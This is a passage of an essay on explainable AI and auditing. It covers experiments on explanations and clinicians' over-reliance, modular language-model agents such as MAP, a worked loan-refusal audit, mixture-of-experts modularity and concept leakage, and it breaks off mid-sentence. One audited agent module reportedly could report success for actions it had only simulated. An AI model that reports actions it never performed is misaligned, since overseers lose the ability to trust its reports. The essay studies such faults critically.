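The heat maps may have reduced the harm from biased advice by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study can't rule out a modest benefit, but clinicians with heat maps still did much worse with biased advice than with no advice.

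Some of the maps gave clinicians good reason for suspicion. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an X-ray where the map highlighted areas outside the lungs that show signs of age, such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Jabbour says in the article that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A doctor who doesn't know that highlighted bones suggest the model is estimating age might take the map as evidence of a careful examination.

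*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from brain scans. In one study, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so favourable findings elsewhere in this literature need some caution.

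### What the experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of this work up to 2024, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

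Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, an AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, training caseworkers to read medical records might protect applicants more than adding explanations to the software.

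The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations than in those without (p = 0.002). This is the most encouraging result for explanations in either review, but it comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for its many comparisons. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. And people could have gained by agreeing more often with an AI that was better than they were. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

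### Reasoning written by a language model

A heat map doesn't show why a region mattered, but a language model can write out an argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

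Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong advice don't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time when they saw the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the few accompanying words were correct. With the list of five, they accepted a wrong first suggestion much more often, in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. The list may have been harmful, but there is little sign that reasoning protected radiologists better than the bare diagnosis did.

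Part of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But the researchers found no significant effect of the reasoning when they kept only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this also removes the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference.

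The groups had only 23 to 30 radiologists each, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, so doctors might be less inclined to look for them. Doctors might also benefit from a sound argument that had nothing to do with the model's computation, so a benefit to them would not show that the written reasoning describes how the model reached its diagnosis.

### When checking is worth the effort

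Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as partly a choice, since people may skip checking if they expect to gain little from the effort. On a harder task, people given explanations used them and over-relied less than people who saw only a prediction. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for doing well.

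This suggests that a benefit office could increase over-reliance without changing its software. If managers judge caseworkers by how many claims they close, spending an hour checking a file hurts the caseworker's record, while a mistake mostly hurts the applicant. A clearer explanation would make checking easier but wouldn't remove the incentive to skip it.

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an office that adopted them might see little change in the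 staff who most needed help.

### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld account for these results by arguing that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. They argue that knowing how the AI reasoned is not enough, and that for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

This fits Jabbour's experiment well. A map that highlights bones may show that the model is unreliable, but the doctor must still work out whether the patient has pneumonia. It also fits Bansal's reviews, since highlighting the cheerful words in a beer review doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the beer overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they varied how hard the explanations were to use and measured over-reliance.

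The flat with three bathrooms fits the theory less well. Anyone could see from the formula how much the extra bathrooms had added, so the mistake was fairly easy to find, but people missed it until a message pointed out the odd layout. So an explanation that makes checking possible may still fail if nothing prompts people to check. Spitzer's results also fit the theory poorly. Radiologists who were given the reasoning could have compared each step with the scan, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who had no reasoning to check.

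The theory also risks being circular, because whenever an explanation fails, a defender can reply that it didn't really allow verification. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure in advance how long people take to check an answer with each explanation, then predict which explanations will reduce over-reliance.

If Fok and Weld are right, some outputs are much better suited to human review than others. A caseworker who sees "200 metres" beside the physiotherapist's sentence can notice the words "about 40 on most days" within seconds. She can't as easily check that the other 179 pages contain nothing relevant. A parole board is worse off, because even the clearest explanation of a score doesn't let anyone verify at the hearing whether a prisoner will reoffend.

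### From the laboratory to the benefit office

Bansal's online workers spent about 13 minutes on the review tasks, learned after every review whether they had been right, and could earn more by beating the AI. Caseworkers use one system for months and may never hear what happened to a claim. Sessions this short can't show whether caseworkers might gradually learn where the software fails or stop checking its output. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that online crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so their results may not carry over to professionals.

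The clinicians in Jabbour's study had expertise, but they were judging written cases, so they couldn't examine the patients and their decisions couldn't harm anyone. Half of the AI advice they saw came from biased models. Bad advice might be much rarer in a hospital, and people may be less alert to errors they seldom see.

Experiments also need a right answer to score decisions against, so Bansal and colleagues kept only unambiguous reviews. Many disputed benefit claims have no such answer, because the dispute is over what "can walk 50 metres" should mean for someone whose condition changes from day to day. The explanations may also be artificial. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, used ranked words from a simple model as explanations and warns that its results may not apply to systems such as ChatGPT.

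An agency could get better evidence by testing its own staff. It could add a few old claims with known errors to the normal workload, show explanations to half the caseworkers, and count how many errors each half catches before any letter goes out. Without a test like this, the agency has little basis for telling a court that a caseworker who sees explanations is a safeguard.

### The applicant as a checker

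These experiments studied the people who make decisions. None tested whether an explanation helps the person affected to find a mistake and challenge it, which is the purpose the Court of Justice gave for the right to an explanation. Even if explanations never made caseworkers more accurate, an applicant would still need to know why an agency refused her in order to challenge the refusal.

The applicant may also be better at checking than the caseworker, because she already knows how far she can walk, while the caseworker has to find the right page. She also has far more to gain from spending an evening on it, and Vasconcelos's results suggest that people check more carefully when they stand to gain more. Glenn Rodríguez spotted the wrong tick on his COMPAS form but couldn't work out how much it had mattered. He needed to predict what the model would do with a different answer, which is the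 only task that people clearly did better with the short, readable formula in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments.

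## How is a system split into modules, and what can then be inspected?

Rudin's rule assumes that an agency can choose between a readable model and an opaque one. Leonelli argues that language models have "closed that choice in many domains", because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. At this point Leonelli cites only Burrell's 2016 article on opacity, which predates today's language models and so can't show that they have closed the choice.

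Leonelli is largely right about reading free text. A decision tree can't take a physiotherapist's letter as input, and doctors describe the same limitation in so many ways that programmers can't write rules for all of them. But once the facts are in columns, a simple model such as the points table or the CORELS list is often enough to make the decision. An agency can also avoid some of the reading by asking applicants on its form, "How far can you walk on most days?", though somebody still has to compare the answer with the evidence. An agency that has already bought a language model and trained its staff to use it can still change systems, although the change would be expensive and the agency may feel that it has no choice.

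An agency may need a language model for one step but not the next. This is a good reason to build the system in modules, because designers can then use a language model for the steps that handle free text and ordinary code for the rest.

### From Soar to language agents

Researchers were building programs from separate memories and decision procedures decades before language models. They called these designs cognitive architectures because many imitated human thinking. Two well-known examples are ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, and Soar. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces the history back to production systems, sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. A thermostat might have the rule "if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off, turn the furnace on".

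Soar keeps such rules in one long-term memory, facts about the world in another and past experiences in a third. A working memory holds the current situation. In each cycle, Soar finds the rules whose conditions match working memory, uses them to propose and rank possible actions, and carries out the best one. An inspector could therefore read the contents of each memory and the rule behind an action. Soar's approach became less popular because it needed many handwritten rules and worked only where programmers could describe the situation in logical terms.

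Sumers and colleagues apply a similar layout to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions. Their framework, CoALA, describes an agent by its memories, the actions available to it, and the loop in which it plans and acts. Some actions are internal, such as retrieving a memory, and others are external, such as sending a message. The language model replaces many of the rules used in Soar, so people don't have to write them all. An inspector can still see what passes between an agent's modules, but many of the modules no longer contain rules that can be read. Sumers and colleagues consider this opacity the main disadvantage of language models compared with production systems.

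### A planner made from GPT-4

The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) shows what such a division can achieve. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built it from six modules, and Nature Communications published a version in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. Each module is the language model GPT-4 with its own instructions and, on most tasks, a few examples:

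- The TaskDecomposer sets an intermediate goal.
- The Actor proposes moves.
- The Monitor rejects moves that break the rules and tells the Actor why.
- The Predictor works out the position after each move.
- The Evaluator estimates how many steps would remain.
- The Orchestrator decides whether the planner has reached a goal.

One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Mondal and colleagues rewrote it to use numbers and lists instead of disks and pegs, so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions of the original in its training text. The table gives results for 3-disk problems.

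| Set-up | Problems solved | Invalid moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
| Several copies of GPT-4 debating, without separate jobs | 25% | 24% |
| MAP | 74% | 0% |
| MAP without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| MAP without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| MAP without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

With four disks, MAP solved 24% of problems and no other method averaged more than 5%. The gain was much smaller on multi-step general-knowledge questions, where MAP scored 87.7% and GPT-4 reasoning step by step scored 84.7%. A newer model than GPT-4 might gain less from the same modules.

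These gains are not evidence of transparency. MAP would have solved just as many puzzles if nobody had kept a log, and each call to GPT-4 is as opaque inside MAP as outside it. The logs did help explain failures, though. In one run MAP failed on six of 24 problems, and Mondal and colleagues traced the failures to mistakes by the TaskDecomposer, Actor and Evaluator, while the other three modules had made no errors. They could locate the mistakes so precisely because the puzzle has exact rules, which let them work out whether each move made progress. A lender reading a similar log has no such rules for deciding, for example, whether the system should have asked for another document.

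### One loan application

Suppose a self-employed decorator asks a bank for $15,000, which she would repay at $400 a month. The bank refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would exceed 40% of their income. She earns $3,000 a month and pays $550 on credit cards. She used to pay $350 on a car loan as well, but she cleared it in March and sent the bank a letter from the car lender to prove it. The bank's system has five modules:

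| Module | Input | Output | Trace entry | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Application form and six bank statements | Income $3,000; new repayment $400 | Names of the seven files, instructions to the model, model version, both figures | A language model reads; code rejects implausible figures |
| Memory lookup | Customer number and the query "existing debts" | January credit report: cards $550, car loan $350 | The query, the 11 files found, the one file passed on | Code finds her files; a language model selects from them |
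| Planning | The figures so far and a list of possible checks | "Calculate affordability, request nothing further" | The options and the choice | A language model |
| Reasoning | $3,000, $400, $550 and $350 | 43%, refuse | The four figures, the version of the formula, the result | Ordinary code |
| Letter writing | Refuse; 43%; limit 40% | "Your debt payments would be too high for your income" | The inputs, the instructions to the model, the letter | A language model |

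The reasoning module correctly calculates that (400 + 550 + 350) ÷ 3,000 is about 43%. The refusal is still wrong, because the memory module passed on the January credit report but left out the March letter. Without the car loan, the figure would be 950 ÷ 3,000, or about 32%, and the bank would lend her the money.

*Transparent, Evaluable, and Accessible Data Agents* (Bahador, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for health insurance claims. Code and a language model check each claim's details, apply business rules, compare the amount with past claims, and write a justification that an auditor can read. The system flags suspicious claims for a person to review and makes no final decisions. Bahador tested it on synthetic data, in which a claim counted as suspicious if, for example, it cost more than three times the average for its procedure. The system's rules check for much the same things,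 so a good result would be weak evidence that it can detect real fraud. In the diagram of the system, the "Business Rule Engine" is inside a reasoning engine that runs on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The diagram doesn't show whether code or the language model applies the rules, which an auditor would need to know before trusting the label.

### What an auditor can do

An auditor investigating why the bank refused the decorator can first compare the files the memory module found with the one it passed on. The March letter is among the 11 files it found, so the bank had the evidence but its system didn't use it. If the letter had never reached the file store, the fault would be elsewhere, perhaps in the post room.

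The auditor can then replay a step. Rerunning the reasoning module without the $350 changes the refusal to an approval, which confirms that the car loan decided the case. Code returns the same result every time, but a language model may not, because the software can pick different words from the same probabilities and the supplier may have updated the model. She should therefore run the memory module perhaps 20 times, with the same version of the model if the bank still has it. If the module omits the letter every time, other customers have probably had the same problem.

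To find out how many, she could test the memory module alone on 500 old files in which staff have marked the documents that matter. She could also replace its language model with a rule that passes on every document from the past 12 months, then rerun old applications and see which decisions change. She needs both tests because a module that does well alone may still do badly in the full system, where its inputs contain other modules' mistakes.

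The bank can also restrict what each module receives. The reasoning module doesn't need the decorator's name, address or marital status, so the bank can withhold them. This works well for a formula with four inputs, but less well for the intake module, because a language model can infer a pregnancy or a religion from bank statements even if it never receives either as a labelled fact.

Restrictions can also make a decision harder to contest. The letter-writing module received only the total of 43%, so it could not mention the car loan. If the bank passed all four figures to the module, the letter could list them and the decorator would see the mistake at once.

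### Enforced isolation

In many systems, text from earlier steps accumulates and passes to later ones, so developers who find an error at one step can't easily tell what that step received. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing workflows in which each step receives only the inputs the developer lists for it. NormCode gives every step a numbered address and saves the state of the run as it goes. To run an intervention test, an auditor can pause before a step, inspect its inputs, change one and continue, or start a second run from the same point and compare the two. NormCode also separates steps that call a language model from steps that only move data, so she can see where a model could have introduced an error.

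Isolation keeps irrelevant text from influencing a later step, but it also prevents that step from detecting an earlier mistake. If one step summarises a contract wrongly, the next step receives only the summary and can't compare it with the original. In the loan case, no module after the memory lookup could have found the March letter.

Guan and colleagues claim that data-moving steps never fail unexpectedly, so any failure must come from a step that calls a language model. This claim is too strong, because a programmer could forget to send the letter to the memory module, and every step would still work as written. They concede that their compiler, which checks a workflow before it runs, "validates structure, not intent".

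The evidence for NormCode is also limited. A NormCode workflow added numbers of up to 150 digits with 100% accuracy, but ordinary Python code did the final arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that isolation makes language models more reliable. NormCode also ran its own compiler as a workflow of about 50 steps. Guan and colleagues have not yet compared NormCode with other frameworks. They advise against using it for simple tasks that need only one or two language model calls, because the benefits don't justify the extra structure.

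### What traces record and what they lack

A complete trace would also record how its entries relate to one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, represent a run as a graph that links documents, searches, intermediate claims and outputs. They distinguish links that show influence from links that show support. A false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the loan case, the $350 influenced the refusal, while the March letter contradicts the claim that the decorator still owes it. An ordinary log would record the influence. Somebody would have to compare the documents to discover the contradiction, because the system never did. (If a trace includes reasons that a language model wrote, whether those reasons are faithful is a further question.)

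Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found three gaps. Few systems combine detailed records with several uses, such as debugging, safety checks and audits. No benchmark in their catalogue tests the whole chain from the first source to the final output. Few systems report traces that would reveal later tampering, which matters because a bank facing a lawsuit might hold the only copy of the record. The team started with 15 works and followed citations to find the rest, so they warn that other systems may exist. Nobody outside the team checked their classifications, and 17 of the works had not been peer reviewed.

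### What the extra structure costs

Splitting the work usually means calling the language model more often. MAP needed about 43 calls for an average Tower of Hanoi problem. In *Explicit Cognitive Allocation*, Manzanilla-Granados, Navarrete-Cazales and colleagues (2025) tested a system that works in separate stages. It frames the question, gathers relevant knowledge, lists methods for investigating the question and then writes an answer. On 20 prompts about farming and the environment, it used about five times as many tokens as the same model without these stages. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and suppliers usually charge for them.

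The results don't support the abstract's claim that the stages kept answers much closer to the original question. Neither system was consistently better, and on a combined measure of how far an answer explored the subject while staying relevant, the plain model often scored higher. The staged system did far better at naming methods of investigation, but it had a stage for listing them, and the measure gave the plain model little credit for methods it mentioned in ordinary prose. Manzanilla-Granados and colleagues did not test whether the answers were correct, and they say the value of their design does not lie in better answers. The staged system used its extra tokens to produce stages that people can inspect.

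For a loan, the extra cost may be worthwhile. If a plain answer costs 2 cents, the staged version costs 10, which is trivial compared with an hour of a loan officer's pay. But the bank gains little unless somebody reads the traces, which also takes staff time.

### How errors add up

Dividing a task also creates more places for it to go wrong. Suppose each of the bank's five modules is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent, nobody corrects them, and any error spoils the decision. The chance that all five are right is

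0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

so about one application in ten contains an error, although each module looks reliable in its own test. With ten modules, the figure falls to 82%. To get 98% of applications right with five modules, the bank would need each module to be right about 99.6% of the time.

When several modules use the same language model, their errors may well be correlated, because a phrase that misleads one module is likely to mislead another. For example, if the model takes "account settled" to mean that a customer has agreed a repayment plan, the memory module may overlook the March letter and the planning module may not generate a question about it.

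Overlapping errors improve the result of the simple calculation. If five modules each fail on 2% of applications, 98% come out right when the modules all fail on the same applications, compared with 90% when no two fail on the same one. Overlap is harmful when one module is supposed to check another, because the checker is then most likely to miss the errors it is there to catch.

Suppose a checker reviews every module's output and the module always corrects the errors it finds:

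| Checker | Each module right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 98.4% | 92% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 99.6% | 98% |
| Catches 80% of errors but spoils 1% of correct outputs | 98.6% | 93% |

The last row accounts for false alarms, where the checker flags a correct output and the module replaces it with a wrong one. Because correct outputs are much more common than errors, even a 1% false alarm rate cancels most of the benefit. A bank should therefore measure how often a checker flags correct outputs as well as how many errors it catches.

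MAP gives some evidence on whether a language model can check itself. In all six failures that Mondal and colleagues examined, both the Actor and the Evaluator had made at least one mistake. This could be because modules that use the same model make mistakes together, but each problem also took dozens of calls, so both modules had many chances to go wrong. Mondal and colleagues looked only at failures, which leaves out problems where one module made up for the other's mistake.

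Checking can help even when the checker runs on the same model as the modules it checks. MAP's Monitor was also GPT-4, yet MAP solved 74% of the 3-disk problems with it and 27% without it. Mondal and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models tried to move between unconnected rooms but recognised the same moves as invalid when asked about them separately. Comparing one move with a stated rule is easier than planning a whole route. The bank could likewise ask a narrow question, such as "Does any document dated after the credit report mention this car loan?", instead of asking the model whether its assessment is correct. Some checks need no language model. A few lines of code could stop the application whenever the memory module leaves out a document newer than the one it passes on.

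## Do the modules do what their names say?

An auditor who blames the memory module for the decorator's refusal assumes that the module searches the bank's files, but its name alone doesn't show that it does. A module is accurately named only if it performs the computation that the name describes, the result can change the system's output, and removing the module harms the named function more than other functions. Removing GPT-4 from MAP, for example, would stop it from planning but would also stop everything else it does, so that alone would not make GPT-4 a planning module.

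### Twenty-five modules in one agent

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues audited an agent built around a language model, from an open code repository. According to its documentation, the agent has 25 mechanisms from cognitive science, such as causal reasoning and theory of mind (working out what others believe). They examined each module's code to answer their four questions, including whether the value the module computes reaches any output.

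| Number of modules | What happened to the computed value |
|---|---|
| 18 | It never reached the output of the working system |
| 4 | It appeared only as decoration, such as the prefix "[FIRM]" on a message, or as data that nothing used |
| 2 | One module discarded its result; the other could report success for actions it had only simulated |
| 1 | The module called a language model but ignored seven results it had just computed |

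None of the 25 modules influenced which steps the program took next.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of this is visible from reading the code. To check their reading, they wrote down 61 predictions and then experimented on 11 of the modules and one module from another system. The experiments confirmed 53 predictions and contradicted five. Two were partly right, and one was too ambiguous to settle. Most of the confirmed predictions were that a module would fail, so the 53 confirmations show how well the auditors had read the code, not that the modules work.

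One module is named after global workspace theory, in which the contents of different mental processes compete for a limited workspace, and the mind broadcasts the winner to all of them. The module gave each source a fixed importance, such as 0.8 or 0.5, regardless of its contents. When Chen and colleagues tried 200 different sets of contents, the module returned the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, every time. It ran without errors, so a log of which modules had run would not have revealed the problem.

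The causal reasoning module would be more worrying in a benefit office. It used the sign of a correlation to decide which of two things caused the other, and was right half the time, no better than chance. When two things shared a cause but did not affect each other, it reported a direct effect in all three tests, with at least 91% confidence. When the auditors asked what would follow from changing something, it returned an empty answer.

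A memory module retrieved the right synonym 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. But each time it encoded an item, it reset the random number generator that the whole program shares, which changed the results of other modules that make random choices. An auditor who switched the memory off and saw those results change might wrongly conclude that it worked.

Some of the faulty modules contained real algorithms. The "least-action planner" did search for plans, but it solved only one of 36 test problems. One fault was a check that compared a plan's total cost with a limit on its number of steps. After Chen and colleagues repaired four faults, the planner solved 23 problems. They had predicted that these repairs would be enough for all 36, but a fifth was needed. They wrote the problems themselves, so the perfect score shows that the repairs worked but not that the planner is good. Its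 name is also still not fully accurate, because the search ignores the "action" it is supposed to minimise.

A buyer would want to know which kind of fault a module has. Repairs like those to the planner took minutes to hours, but Chen and colleagues judged that the causal reasoning module would need to be rewritten from scratch.

The audit covers one agent, which Chen and colleagues chose and do not name, so it can't show how common such modules are. In the second system, Aura, they experimented on only one module, which scores how far the parts of a system work as a whole, and found a different fault. The module's mathematics was sound, and so was a check meant to reject scores that could arise by chance. But the live program gave random noise a score of 0.42 to 0.46 and classed it as integrated. A lookup table listed only two of the program's four subsystems, so the check never ran on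 the one the program had selected.

Language models did the first audit of the agent's code, and nobody measured whether a second set of readers would reach the same verdicts. The experiments contradicted none of the verdicts they tested. For the other 14 modules, the only evidence is the code reading, though each verdict cites line numbers that anyone with the code could check.

### Experts inside a language model

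Many language models are also divided into internal parts, but an auditor can't tell what these parts do by reading them. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many smaller neural networks, called experts. A component called the router selects a few experts to process each token, which saves computation. If each expert specialized in a different subject, the router's choices would show what kind of processing went into an answer.

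In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this idea on Command A+, a Cohere model whose weights are public. Each layer has 128 experts, and the router picks eight for each token. They ran labelled text through the model and recorded the router's choices. For each of six subjects (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they selected the 16 experts most strongly associated with that kind of text. They fixed these six families in advance, then disabled one at a time by preventing the router from choosing its members, so that other experts took over.

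They measured harm by how much less probability the model gave to the correct text, on a logarithmic scale. A family counted as a module if disabling it did more harm to its own subject than disabling 16 random experts did, and if

largest harm to another subject ÷ harm to its own subject ≤ 1/3

They compared languages with other languages and skills with other skills. The third column gives the harm a family had to exceed to beat random experts.

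| Family | Harm to its own subject | Random experts | Largest harm elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

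On these figures, Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass, though Spanish does so by only 0.002. When Salomone and colleagues applied a stricter rule that allows for sampling error, only Arabic passed. Disabling the Arabic family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. They had used a compressed version of the model, but when they repeated the test at full precision, Arabic was again the only family to pass.

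The result for mathematics depends on the measure of harm. Its ratio in the table is even lower than Arabic's. But when the researchers scored the model's answers, disabling the mathematics family lowered the score by 16 percentage points on maths problems and 11 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so the harm extended well beyond maths. The samples were small, with 25 maths problems and 80 questions on the broad test, and the 16-point drop amounts to four problems.

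Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, while maths, code and general reasoning share mechanisms. But Chinese also has a distinctive script, and it failed to separate. They acknowledge that they can't explain why Arabic is special.

The result doesn't rule out other modules in Command A+. The researchers grouped experts into families based on which ones the router tended to choose, and a real module might consist of experts that this method missed. They also ran their method on another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and recovered the separation between language and task experts that earlier work had reported. However, the results for that model cover which experts the router chose, not how reliably the disabling test detects a module.

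### Training experts to specialise

The experts in Command A+ might have specialised more if somebody had trained them to. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) describes MiCRo, a model whose experts were trained to specialise. The team made four copies of each layer of a small language model, to serve as experts in language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. GPT-4o labelled every sentence in 3,055 worked answers with the expert that should handle it, and the team trained each expert on the sentences assigned to it. They trained the router on the same answers, then trained the whole model on 939,000 general examples. The experts largely kept their specialities through this last stage, although the training didn't require it.

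Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two maths benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. The two experts are copies of the same layers, so the drop came specifically from losing the logic expert, not just from losing a quarter of the model. This is better evidence that a module does what its name says than was available for any of the 25 modules in Chen's audit.

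The other modules match their names less closely. Removing the language expert substantially lowered performance on most tasks, which may be expected since every task is presented in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that some groups of questions needed several experts. In an earlier version of the experiments, for example, removing the world expert significantly harmed performance on social questions.

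The name "Logic" may also be too broad. Of the 1,027 examples chosen to represent that expert's field, 627 were maths problems. The benchmarks show that the expert matters for maths, but they don't show that it could apply the exceptions in a benefits statute.

AlKhamissi and colleagues write that MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable models, which is only partly true. The largest version in the paper, with 3 billion parameters (learned numbers), scored lower than an undivided model trained on the same data on two tests, with 57.2% against 58.0% on a set of school maths problems and 45.4% against 48.6% on a broad knowledge test. Command A+ is much larger, with 218 billion parameters. The training method also failed to produce specialists in a 3-billion-parameter model with a more common design, in which the experts in a layer share some of their components.

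### What a record of active experts leaves out

GGBA's *EPFL researchers build a brain-inspired AI model that is more transparent* (2026) gives the example of splitting a dinner bill when one friend is quietly short of money. The model, MiCRo, sends the numbers to its logic expert and the social cues to its social expert. According to the article, this separation makes it easier to see how the model reaches its answers.

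The router's record shows which expert handled each word, but not whether the expert's computation was correct. Two versions of MiCRo could send the same words to the same experts, and only one might divide the bill correctly. Each expert is a neural network whose weights nobody can read, so finding out what it computed takes the same methods as for any other language model. The logic expert can also use all the earlier words in the text when it processes a number, including the words about the friend's money.

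A record of which experts were active also doesn't show that the answer depended on them. In Command A+, Salomone and colleagues disabled up to 32 of the experts that the router used most widely across subjects. The model's score on the broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell by only about 11 percentage points, presumably because other experts could do much of the same work. An auditor going by how often the router chose each expert would have ranked the disabled ones near the top.

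### Right answers from the wrong steps

Researchers had found the same problem in neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling small trained networks into a program. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program finds the dogs, keeps the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. Developers typically train the modules only on whether the final answer is right, so the modules can divide the work differently from the steps in the program, even though the program looks like an explanation of the answer.

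Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, compared the objects that modules found in pictures with the objects they should have found. Experts marked the correct objects for each step in 536 examples. The researchers scored the match on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the networks could reach at most 0.89. One network answered 71.2% of questions correctly, but its modules scored only 0.11.

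Its counting module had access to the picture and could do the other modules' work. In one case, the "find" module returned meaningless results for most of the picture, yet the count was correct. The way the network processed text could also let one module do another's work. In the phrase "red car", the "find" module is supposed to look only at the word "car". But the network's representation of "car" already includes information from the surrounding words, so "find" might select only the red cars and leave nothing for the colour filter to remove. An auditor reading the program would still expect "find" to return every car.

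Subramanian and colleagues used a counting module that had no access to the picture, trained "find" and "filter" on pictures with labelled objects, and hid the surrounding words. With these changes, the modules' score rose sharply to 0.47, while accuracy fell slightly to 68.7%. The modules were still far from doing what their names describe.

In a similar system for questions about written passages, training the modules on their own outputs made them more faithful without reducing accuracy. It also helped with unfamiliar questions. When the system was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, the extra training raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. There was no such benefit for pictures, where the least faithful network tended to do best on unfamiliar questions. Good performance on new cases therefore doesn't reliably show that the modules do what they should.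 MiCRo's sentence labels are a similar remedy, because they specify which part of the work belongs to each expert.

### A concept score that carries something else

Concept bottleneck models, also introduced in 2020, seem to avoid this problem by giving people named quantities to read. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes them, they work in two steps:

concept scores = g(input)

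prediction = f(concept scores)

The function g might turn an X-ray into scores for "fluid in the lungs" and "enlarged heart", and f would use only those scores to make a diagnosis. A doctor could read the scores and correct any that were wrong.

A score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to decide who needs intensive care, with fluid in the lungs as its only concept. The model recommends intensive care when the fluid score is above 0.9. The hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves a mark on the image.

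| Patient | Fluid in the lungs? | Machine | Fluid score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Portable | 0.95 | Intensive care |
| Ben | Yes | Fixed | 0.85 | Ordinary ward |
| Carla | No | Fixed | 0.10 | Ordinary ward |

The scores correctly separate the patients with fluid from the one without, so a test of how well the model detects fluid would reveal no fault. But Anna and Ben both have fluid, and their scores differ because of the machine. A doctor who saw only the scores would think the model was simply more certain about Anna's lungs.

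Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task when

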